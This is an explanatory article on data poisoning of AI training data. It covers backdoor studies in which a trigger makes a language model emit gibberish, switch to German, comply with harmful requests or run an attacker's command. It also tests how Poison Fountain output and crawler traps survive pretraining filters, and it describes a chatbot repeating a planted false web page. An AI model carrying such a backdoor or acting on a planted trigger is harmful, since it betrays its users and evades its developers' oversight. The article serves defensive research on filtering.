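# Data poisoning defences and the research incentive created by published poison

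## Poisoned training data, data filtering and the incentive question

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what an AI model learns. Researchers call these examples poison. Modern models get their abilities from data rather than from hand-written rules. Training a language model, for instance, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model can predict the next word across a very large body of text. Anyone who can change that text can therefore change the model to some degree.

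The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. It lists few attacks outside the laboratory, including two on systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in 2016 and withdrew it after less than a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

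Developers today mostly train large models in separate stages. They pretrain a model on a very large general corpus, most of it from the open web, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset they have chosen. Outsiders can try to poison the pretraining data because anyone can publish on the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, for about $60. The price was so low because these datasets are lists of links to files on websites that the compilers do not own.

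### What counts as poison

A web corpus holds plenty of bad material that nobody planted, such as outdated facts, clumsy machine translation and honest mistakes. NSA (2025), writing with partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, warns that inaccurate data can arrive by accident or through malice. The model may learn the same thing either way, because a lie and a mistake can have the same wording. Poison differs from other bad data in its intent, which matters a great deal to whoever builds the filter, because a poisoner can study a new check and write something that passes it, while honest mistakes don't change in response. Security researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker.

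A writer's intent is also hard to judge from the page alone. The agencies therefore put much of their effort into provenance, the record of where an example came from and how it has changed. For example, they advise dataset compilers to store a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every file, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can discard files that no longer match. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the file since the compiler listed it, but someone may have poisoned it before then.

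NIST sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants, and the aims differ enough to need different defences.

- General degradation makes the whole model worse. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers added training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more genuine messages.
- A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on one narrow matter, such as a belief or a preference. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed short passages that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, into pretraining text. The resulting models leaned towards the favoured brand.
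- A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. Its creators put a small patch on some training images and gave those images a false label. The classifier then assigned that label to any picture with the patch on it.

Developers usually notice poisoning that degrades a model generally, because ordinary performance scores fall. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Backdoors are also hard to detect because, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, so standard tests don't reveal them. Data cleaning works better when poison makes up a fairly large share of the data, so attackers face a trade-off between a strong effect and a low chance of discovery.

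Li and colleagues group the defences by when they act. Before training, a developer can find and remove suspicious examples. During training, the developer can favour reliable examples or limit the harm from poisoned ones. After training, a developer with the weights and a small set of clean data can test whether the model is poisoned, screen its inputs for triggers, or retrain it towards normal behaviour. For web text, a filtering pipeline built for other reasons does most of the removal before training.

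### From web page to training corpus

The best-documented pipelines belong to open projects such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3, the last of which is the corpus for the Olmo 3 language models. The order varies somewhat between them. Some identify the language before they apply rules about quality, for instance, and others do it afterwards. A typical sequence runs like this:

1. Crawling. An automated program fetches pages. Open projects mostly start from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97 per cent of the documents available to Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM. Nobody selects for quality here. Pages are missing mainly because site owners refuse automated visitors or limit their requests.
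2. Text extraction. Software strips out code, menus and boilerplate and keeps what looks like the main text. Some third-party material disappears as a side effect: Graf and colleagues found that the content of automated advertisements did not reach the extracted text at all.
3. Address blocklists. The developer drops whole sites by web address. Such lists usually cover pornography, spam and sites that spread malware.
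4. Rule-based filters. These check things a program can count, such as the length of the document, the length of its words, the ratio of symbols to words and the amount of repetition. Their targets are broken pages, keyword lists and stray code.
5. Language identification. A small classifier estimates which language the text is in. The Dolma 3 rules keep a page only if the estimated probability of English exceeds 0.65, and they also require at least two very common English words.
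6. Deduplication. This stage removes copies and near-copies, which waste computing time and which models tend to memorise.
7. Quality classifier. A small model scores each document, and the developer drops the low scorers. Developers train the classifier on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. In Dolma 3 the pass mark depends on the topic of the page.
8. Rewriting. Some developers then have another language model rephrase the surviving pages, so that the model in training learns more from the same amount of text and computing.

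The survival rate of a pipeline stage is the share of incoming poisoned documents that get through it, and the rates of successive stages multiply. If three stages each let through half of the poisoned documents they receive, one in eight reaches the corpus. A pipeline can therefore remove much of the poison even if no single stage is very effective.

Most of these filtering steps, though, are meant to remove low-quality text, not text planted by an attacker. The blocklist comes closest to a security measure, but it mainly targets sites that are bad for human visitors. Graf and colleagues observe that the usual filters judge whole documents and were not designed specifically to detect adversarial insertions. A false paragraph in a long, otherwise respectable page therefore gets the same score as the rest of the page.

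Zhang and colleagues point out that quality filtering assumes a document's surface quality reflects its content. This is reasonable for ordinary web text, since people who write carefully tend to check their facts, but it fails when someone writes carefully in order to deceive. Rules that catch spam will often catch gibberish too, but a quality classifier will score a fluent article much the same whether or not it contains a wrong figure. Pipelines for program code have the same weakness. StarCoder2, an open project for code models, adds checks on syntax and structure, but a program with flawless syntax can still compute the wrong answer. Rewriting the training text does not fix this either. When Graf and colleagues tested it, the rephrasing removed nonsense but kept many of the planted claims, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

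It is unclear how far this applies to the large commercial developers. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that these developers may crawl and filter quite differently from the open projects. Outsiders cannot inspect the developers' pipelines.

### Misleading a chatbot that searches the web

A false web page can also change a chatbot's answers without altering its training data, and commentators often confuse this with data poisoning. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a page on his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that does not exist. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact.

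The security writer Bruce Schneier presented this as proof that a single website is enough to poison training data, in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). That diagnosis is very probably wrong, because developers do not normally retrain a large model overnight, and a day is too short for a new page to pass through crawling, filtering and training. Many chatbots, however, search the web when a question comes in and give the model the text they find along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model is then summarising a bad source, and its weights have not changed.

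Later events fit that reading. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that Google's summary soon stopped naming any journalist, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story fake and linked to Germain's page. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title from him with her own page and failed. Germain attributed her failure to several other pages, including his own BBC article about the stunt, which had repeated his claim and given it more weight with search engines. None of this is a technical account from the companies, so the role of live search remains an inference, but it would explain how quickly both the error and the correction appeared.

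The relevant defence depends on whether the poison reaches a model through search or through training. A search company can demote or exclude a misleading page, and the next answer improves. Poison in a training corpus has to survive the whole pipeline to have any effect, and the effect may not appear until a new model is released months later. It then stays in the weights until the developer retrains or repairs the model. The same page can reach models both ways. If a crawler archived Germain's hot-dog ranking and the filters let it through, the ranking would end up in training data as well.

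### The claim that poison pays for its own antidote

In *Poison Fountain*, a thread of 11 January 2026 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called atomic128 drew attention to a service of the same name that gives AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Another user, randomcatuser, objected that the publishers were "making it so that researchers will have to invent techniques to “de-poison” data", and added that this would perhaps contribute to long-term advances in intelligent data filtering. If that is right, publishing poison to slow AI development may instead contribute to it.

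Another user in the thread made a similar point more mockingly, describing AI laboratories that thank the poisoners for "the free work", scrape the poison, use it to improve their cleaning pipelines, and keep hashes of the files to block further copies.

These two comments describe different mechanisms. "Free work" is about a supply of samples. Someone building a filter needs known poisonous examples to train a detector or to measure its recall (the share of all poisoned examples that it catches). They also need clean examples to measure the false positive rate (the share of clean material that it wrongly flags). Published poison provides the poisonous examples for free, but their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble what the filter will later have to catch. A participant in the same thread noted that Poison Fountain generates fresh material with a language model, so a fixed text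 pattern would not catch it, and neither would a list of hashes.

"Have to invent" refers to a motive to act. On this reading, publication turns a hypothetical threat into a current one, and laboratories, funders and academics assign people to the problem who would otherwise have worked on something else. A paper could have this effect even if it described an attack and withheld the data, and a large public collection of poison could go unused because nobody felt threatened by it.

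If published poison helps defence research by supplying material, defence papers will use it for training or testing. If it helps by motivating researchers, work on defences should begin or grow after poison is published, and researchers should cite the publication as a reason. Motivation is harder to establish because some of the work would have happened anyway. Developers already had reason to clean their data, as spam and junk also make models worse.

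Better filtering also affects publishers of poisoned data differently, depending on their aims. Saboteurs want to damage models. Poison Fountain's stated purpose is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and a filter that catches its output defeats that purpose. Self-protecting creators want their own work left alone. They include artists who treat their pictures with Nightshade, a tool that makes images harmful to train on, and site owners who run crawler traps, which feed automated visitors endless generated pages. A filter that discards their work gives many of them roughly what they wanted, but they lose when a developer removes the protection and trains on the work anyway. Researchers publish attacks, poisoned datasets and poisoned models so that others can build and test defences, and better filters are the result they want. They can also tell users exactly which examples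 are poisoned, while saboteurs have every reason to hide this.

Outright data poisoning seems to be uncommon among AI's online opponents. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 anti-AI actions in posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 55.8 per cent of the actions targeted crawling or pretraining data, mainly through image cloaking, which makes small changes to pictures to mislead models. Only 4.6 per cent involved data poisoning. The counts include actions people discussed as well as those they said they had taken, so they indicate interest in poisoning better than the amount of poison on the web.

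## The 250-document study and what it demands of a filter

Until late 2025, research on poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In 2024, for instance, Yiming Zhang and co-authors set the share at 0.1 per cent. The assumption was fairly reassuring, because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that the next study used.

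In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every model size they tried. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concluded that poisoning attacks could be more feasible than researchers had believed.

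### How the study worked

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found makes good use of a computing budget. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

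The poison planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a short trigger phrase appeared. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests is harder to study at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, so gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

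With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, it was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents the four curves largely overlapped, and with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

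The title uses "near-constant" because the number varied a little. In the charts, the 7-billion and 13-billion models start producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million model after somewhere between 150 and 250. So the larger models, if anything, learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more efficiently from each example, which could offset the extra clean data. But model size doesn't explain everything, because the 600-million model learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on the half, standard or double corpus.

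### Ratio, order and further clean training

To run experiments with less compute, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

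A model trains on batches of examples and adjusts its weights once per batch. When poison filled more of each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. The team guesses that learning takes a certain number of separate adjustments, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch partly wastes them. This probably matters little in practice, since real poison would be spread thinly across batches.

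Timing within pretraining mattered even less. The team trained versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches on entirely poisoned batches. With the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) held equal, all three versions had learned the backdoor after four batches. Four batches hold about 4,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250, even within this paper.

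Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. In one set of runs, the team waited until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued with clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three such runs and declined to explain the pattern. In another test, they added five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining. Success then declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took much more training than the last.

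Just after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger kept much of its effect. A defender who tested the model with similar phrases would then be less likely to notice the backdoor.

In fine-tuning, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They repeated the language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, success passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs:

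S = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Here S is the success rate, n is the dataset size and p is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula describes the shape of the relationship better than the exact numbers, since it predicts 80 per cent success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, below the range the team measured. The team also warns that small changes in the data could yield a different equation.

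Other training choices affected the number of poisoned examples an attack needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

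The team also tried a small imitation of safety training on the models that switched to German, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's switching rate to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 cut Pythia's almost to zero. However, these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have examples that do so.

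### How far the result extends

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Earlier researchers found such behaviour harder to plant than gibberish. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small compared with the leading commercial systems.

For anyone designing a filter, the larger gap is that the researchers put the poison straight into the training corpus, so 250 is the number of documents that must reach the model. An attacker would have to publish many more if most did not survive the pipeline. Graf and colleagues, allowing for a lower survival rate than they had estimated, put the number at 100,000 to one million web pages. The 250-document study also did not test whether ordinary filters would have removed its poisoned documents. These contained long stretches of random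 tokens, so rules against spam and broken text might well have caught many of them.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 250-document study. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned corpora, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked.

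Even by that generous measure, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs with 250 poisoned documents. In four runs with 2,500 documents, the success rate ranged from zero to 1.4 per cent. But when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5 per cent with another.

These zeros show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, but they don't refute the earlier finding. Running a specific command is harder to plant than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs before. Either difference could explain the result.

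Success in the new runs doesn't follow a simple rule based on the number or share of poisoned documents either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same type of trigger, the success rate was 0.6 per cent in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance plays a large part. In three runs of the largest model at a higher dose that differed only in random seed, the success rate varied from 3.8 to 20 per cent.

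Hu and colleagues also credit the 250-document study with showing that backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not establish this, and the results of their simulated safety training suggested the opposite. The newer experiment is better evidence that backdoors survive, but it used much higher doses of poison.

Fine-tuning studies mostly support the idea that the count of poisoned examples matters, but they disagree widely about how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in 161 trials and found that the attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. In at least one exception, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov,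 Dur and colleagues, 2026), the share of poison mattered rather than the count. The safest reading is that a given attack on a given training set-up often has a threshold that clean data does little to raise, but that this threshold can't be inferred from a different attack.

The finding also concerns backdoors, and it may not carry over to poison meant to degrade a model in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats that kind of damage as a function of the share of corrupted text. Few clean examples compete with a rare trigger phrase, but thousands of true statements may compete with a false one about a common subject. The finding therefore does not establish that 250 bad pages can noticeably lower the overall quality of a large model.

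### When clean data makes poison stronger

In the experiments above, extra clean data mostly failed to protect the model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made a fixed set of poison more effective. Their poison was 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

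The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose requests did not include the name. The fine-tuned model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. They saw a similar effect in a small image classifier. With 500 poisoned images, it misread 9.8 per cent of test digits that carried the trigger, and adding 9,000 clean images raised this to 60.5 per cent.

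Their explanation is that the poison on its own is ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples show the task without the name, and that leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

L is the fraction of the planted trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. The number of poisoned examples is p, and the number of clean ones is m. The factor q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poison. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

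With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poison, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The number of poisoned examples still limits L, to about 0.06 for 100 examples, however much clean data one adds. This fits the experiments, in which one model needed about 500 poisoned examples even alongside 100,000 clean ones.

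Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and did not test pretraining, so the effect may not appear in web-scale corpora. Even so, a developer who trains a small test model on a suspicious batch and sees nothing wrong may still get a backdoor after mixing that batch with clean data of the same kind. Examining examples one at a time can also miss the poison, because a list of numbers does not look like an instruction to speak German.

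### Recall, false positives and the documents that remain

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding clean data doesn't make it harder. If it needed a fixed share of the corpus, doubling the clean data would double the attacker's work. Filtering helps in both cases, since a filter that removes nine-tenths of the poison forces the attacker to plant ten times as much. With a fixed number, though, the developer has to get the count of surviving poisoned documents below a threshold that doesn't rise as the corpus grows. Anthropic therefore calls for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples, and Hu and colleagues say that filters need "near-perfect recall".

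Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which 10,000 are poisoned, and a filter with 97.5 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate. These figures are hypothetical.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9,750 | 9,999,900 |
| Left in the corpus | 250 | 989,990,100 |

The filter catches nearly all the poison but still misses 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in the gibberish experiments. It also flags about 10 million documents, of which roughly one in a thousand is poisoned. Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on clean documents produces far more false alarms than true detections.

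How much the false positives matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove 1 per cent of the corpus. For ordinary web text that is probably tolerable, since pipelines already discard a great deal. The loss would matter more if the errors fell mainly on something scarce, such as documents in a small language. Having people check the flagged documents is not feasible, because at one minute each it would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the number flagged to about 110,000, of which one in eleven would be poison. A large team could check that many, but they would still not catch the 250 documents the filter missed.

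To leave no more than k of P poisoned documents, a filter needs a recall of at least 1 − k/P. Leaving no more than 100, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiments, requires 99 per cent recall when the crawl contains 10,000 poisoned documents and 99.9 per cent when it contains 100,000. If an attacker plants ten times as many poisoned documents, the developer must therefore cut the filter's miss rate to a tenth to keep the same limit.

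A second filter can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. One that caught 90 per cent of the remaining 250 documents would leave 25. But the documents that pass the first filter are likely to be the well-written ones, so a second filter that looks for similar signs of bad writing would miss many of them too.

Developers would also struggle to confirm that a filter is this good. On a test set of 100 known poisoned documents, a filter with 97.5 per cent recall would miss 2.5 on average, and a filter with 99 per cent recall would miss one. That difference is too small to distinguish from luck. A reliable comparison would take thousands of examples that resemble what attackers write. Souly and colleagues held back code and data that might have helped attackers, so their paper gave other researchers a reason to work on filters but no ready-made set of poisoned documents for testing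 them.

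## Poison Fountain and crawler traps tested against pretraining filters

Researchers can test filters on realistic poison from Poison Fountain, which serves faulty text and code to anyone who requests a page and produces new output for every request. Participating website operators send this output to suspected AI crawlers in place of their own pages. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, and the code resembles ordinary source files in several languages, but much of both is wrong.

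### Who runs Poison Fountain

The Register, a technology news site, reported on the project in January 2026. Futurism wrote that month that the project had launched the week before, but Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. The project's website says the people behind it agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. One of them told The Register anonymously that "what's left is weapons" because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

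The same person said the project's members work for major US AI companies. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report, adds that the source claims to work for a large American technology company and says the project has backup hosting in case someone shuts it down. Both outlets rely on The Register's anonymous source, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim publicly. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that people directly involved in AI development conceived the project.

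In February 2026 the developer opened a Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, and by June had announced 11 new versions of the generator. Participating websites all draw on the same feed, so their operators did not have to do anything to get each new version. The community's stated goal is to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026.

Poison Fountain looks more like one developer's project than a broad movement. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written 53.6 per cent of the posts whose author they could identify. Several people could share an account, so this doesn't rule out a group of insiders. A commenter in atomic128's thread pointed out that the central feed also carries a risk for participants, because a site that relays pages from an anonymous service may host material that its owner would never have agreed to publish.

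### How crawler traps differ

Crawler traps mainly waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Each generated page links only to more generated pages.

A developer released Nepenthes, one of the best-known traps, in January 2025. It sends its pages slowly to hold the crawler for longer. It generates text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the preceding ones in a sample text. Short phrases therefore look normal, but whole sentences make no sense. Iocaine, which appeared in the same month, sits in front of an existing website and returns pages of titles, strings of words and links, with no actual article.

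Large companies offer traps too. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian digest of an article from the technology site MakeUseOf, describes AI Labyrinth, a product of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The trap leads crawlers through AI-written pages, and its users include the Associated Press and Condé Nast.

Zhang and colleagues measured a trap's effect on a crawler by running Iocaine and an ordinary test site with similar pages on their own machines. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request led to an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the crawler would have continued until it reached a limit set by its owner. When the team stopped it at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit.

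Traps and poison overlap. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes Iocaine as a nonsense generator meant to make scraped text less useful, in the hope that scraping will stop paying for itself. But a trap can succeed even if a filter later deletes every page it produced, because the developer has already paid to fetch them. Poison Fountain's pages have no effect unless they pass the filters and enter training.

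### What the researchers tested

People who discuss these tools disagree about whether filters stop the output. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads that contained testable claims about it. In 11 threads, posters claimed that the output gets through pretraining filters, and in 16, they expected the filters to remove it.

The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with the Nepenthes text generator, which they trained on old books for half the pages and on web text for the rest.

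A survival rate means little without a comparison, because filtering pipelines discard most of the web anyway. The team therefore ran three kinds of genuine material through the same filters:

- Curated corpora: 2,000 documents from FineWeb and 2,000 source files from The Stack, a large collection of program code. Their compilers had already filtered both.
- Raw data: 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and 2,000 source files from 104 projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site.
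- Technical documentation: 2,000 documents from seven open-source software projects, matched in length to Poison Fountain's text.

They reproduced three public pipelines for text (FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older web corpus) and the StarCoder2 pipeline for code. They also ran filters individually to see which properties of a document led to its removal.

Three researchers first read a random sample of 322 documents to establish that Poison Fountain's output was actually wrong. They called a document defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. By that standard, 66.5 per cent of the code and 69.6 per cent of the text was defective. One program had its two cases reversed, so it saved nothing when there was something to save. A sports report mentioned the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

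The readers found no defect in the remaining third. They do not report a matching audit of ordinary GitHub code, which also has plenty of accidental bugs, so it is unclear how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

### Code with valid syntax and wrong logic

The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, nearly the same share as it kept of real code (95.0 per cent of the raw GitHub files and 95.3 per cent of The Stack). Among the documents the readers had checked, filtering only slightly reduced the defective share, from 66.5 per cent to 65.2 per cent.

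This is what one would expect given what the filters check. StarCoder2's filters remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files and files with an odd layout, such as very long lines. Zhang and colleagues added stricter tests. A parser, which checks that code follows its language's grammar, accepted 99.7 per cent of the poisoned files. Unresolved references to outside libraries appeared in 3.0 per cent of the poisoned files and 10.0 per cent of files in The Stack, so on this measure the poison looked cleaner than the real code. Among Python files that used the standard library, 3.4 per cent of the poisoned ones and 3.8 per cent of the real ones named something that doesn't exist in it.

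The 93.6 per cent figure describes what would happen if someone uploaded the poisoned code to GitHub. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, whereas Poison Fountain serves pages to web crawlers.

### Text that fails for the wrong reason

Survival of the text varied enormously between pipelines. The figures are percentages of documents that reached the end:

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
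| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Curated FineWeb text | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

FineWeb removed Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages, and C4 removed the two at about the same rate. Of the raw web pages that passed language identification, 33.2 per cent survived FineWeb and 46.8 per cent survived C4. Poisoned text survived both pipelines more often than raw pages as a whole, but that comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because only 28.1 per cent of the raw pages were in English and the pipelines drop other languages.

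FineWeb kept only 1.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's imitation technical documentation, but it kept even less of the real documentation (0.3 per cent). A single rule accounted for 97.2 per cent of the removals. The rule comes from the Gopher set, a widely used list of quality checks named after an earlier language model, and requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. Technical documentation often fails this check because it is full of numbers and symbols.

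FineWeb's filter rejects 87 per cent of Poison Fountain's text, but it also rejects 99.7 per cent of genuine documentation. A developer who relaxed the rule to recover useful manuals would probably let the poison through as well.

DCLM's figure of 0.1 per cent is no better as evidence of detection, since that pipeline also rejected almost 99 per cent of FineWeb's curated text. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, it passed 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also passed 89.7 per cent of Iocaine's pages, which contain no article. FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that rates educational value, gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher score than FineWeb's own text, 1.21 against 1.14. The team suggests that it rewards the style of technical documentation.

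### Perplexity and the single wrong number

The 250-document study used perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, to recognise gibberish. A filter can use it too. For a document of N tokens, the model gives each token a probability based on those before it, and the filter calculates

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token number i. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter removes documents above some cutoff.

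Text made of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will typically have a perplexity of 50,000 or more, because no model can predict them. A false number in a fluent page barely changes the perplexity, because the formula averages over the whole document. If an error on a 1,000-token page with a perplexity of 31 replaces a token of probability 0.5 with one of probability 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 31.3, a change far smaller than the normal variation between unpoisoned pages.

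The measurements fit this reasoning. Using DistilGPT2, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues found a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb's. The poisoned text was easier to predict than real web text, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to keep it. It also had lower perplexity than the web text under two larger models.

The filter worked much better on Nepenthes, but only if the team first removed the page's formatting code. Then just 1.2 per cent of the pages based on books and 1.1 per cent of those based on web text passed. With the code left in, 68.1 and 23.4 per cent passed, because its tags are very predictable and lower the page's average perplexity. However, the public pipelines in the study don't include a perplexity filter.

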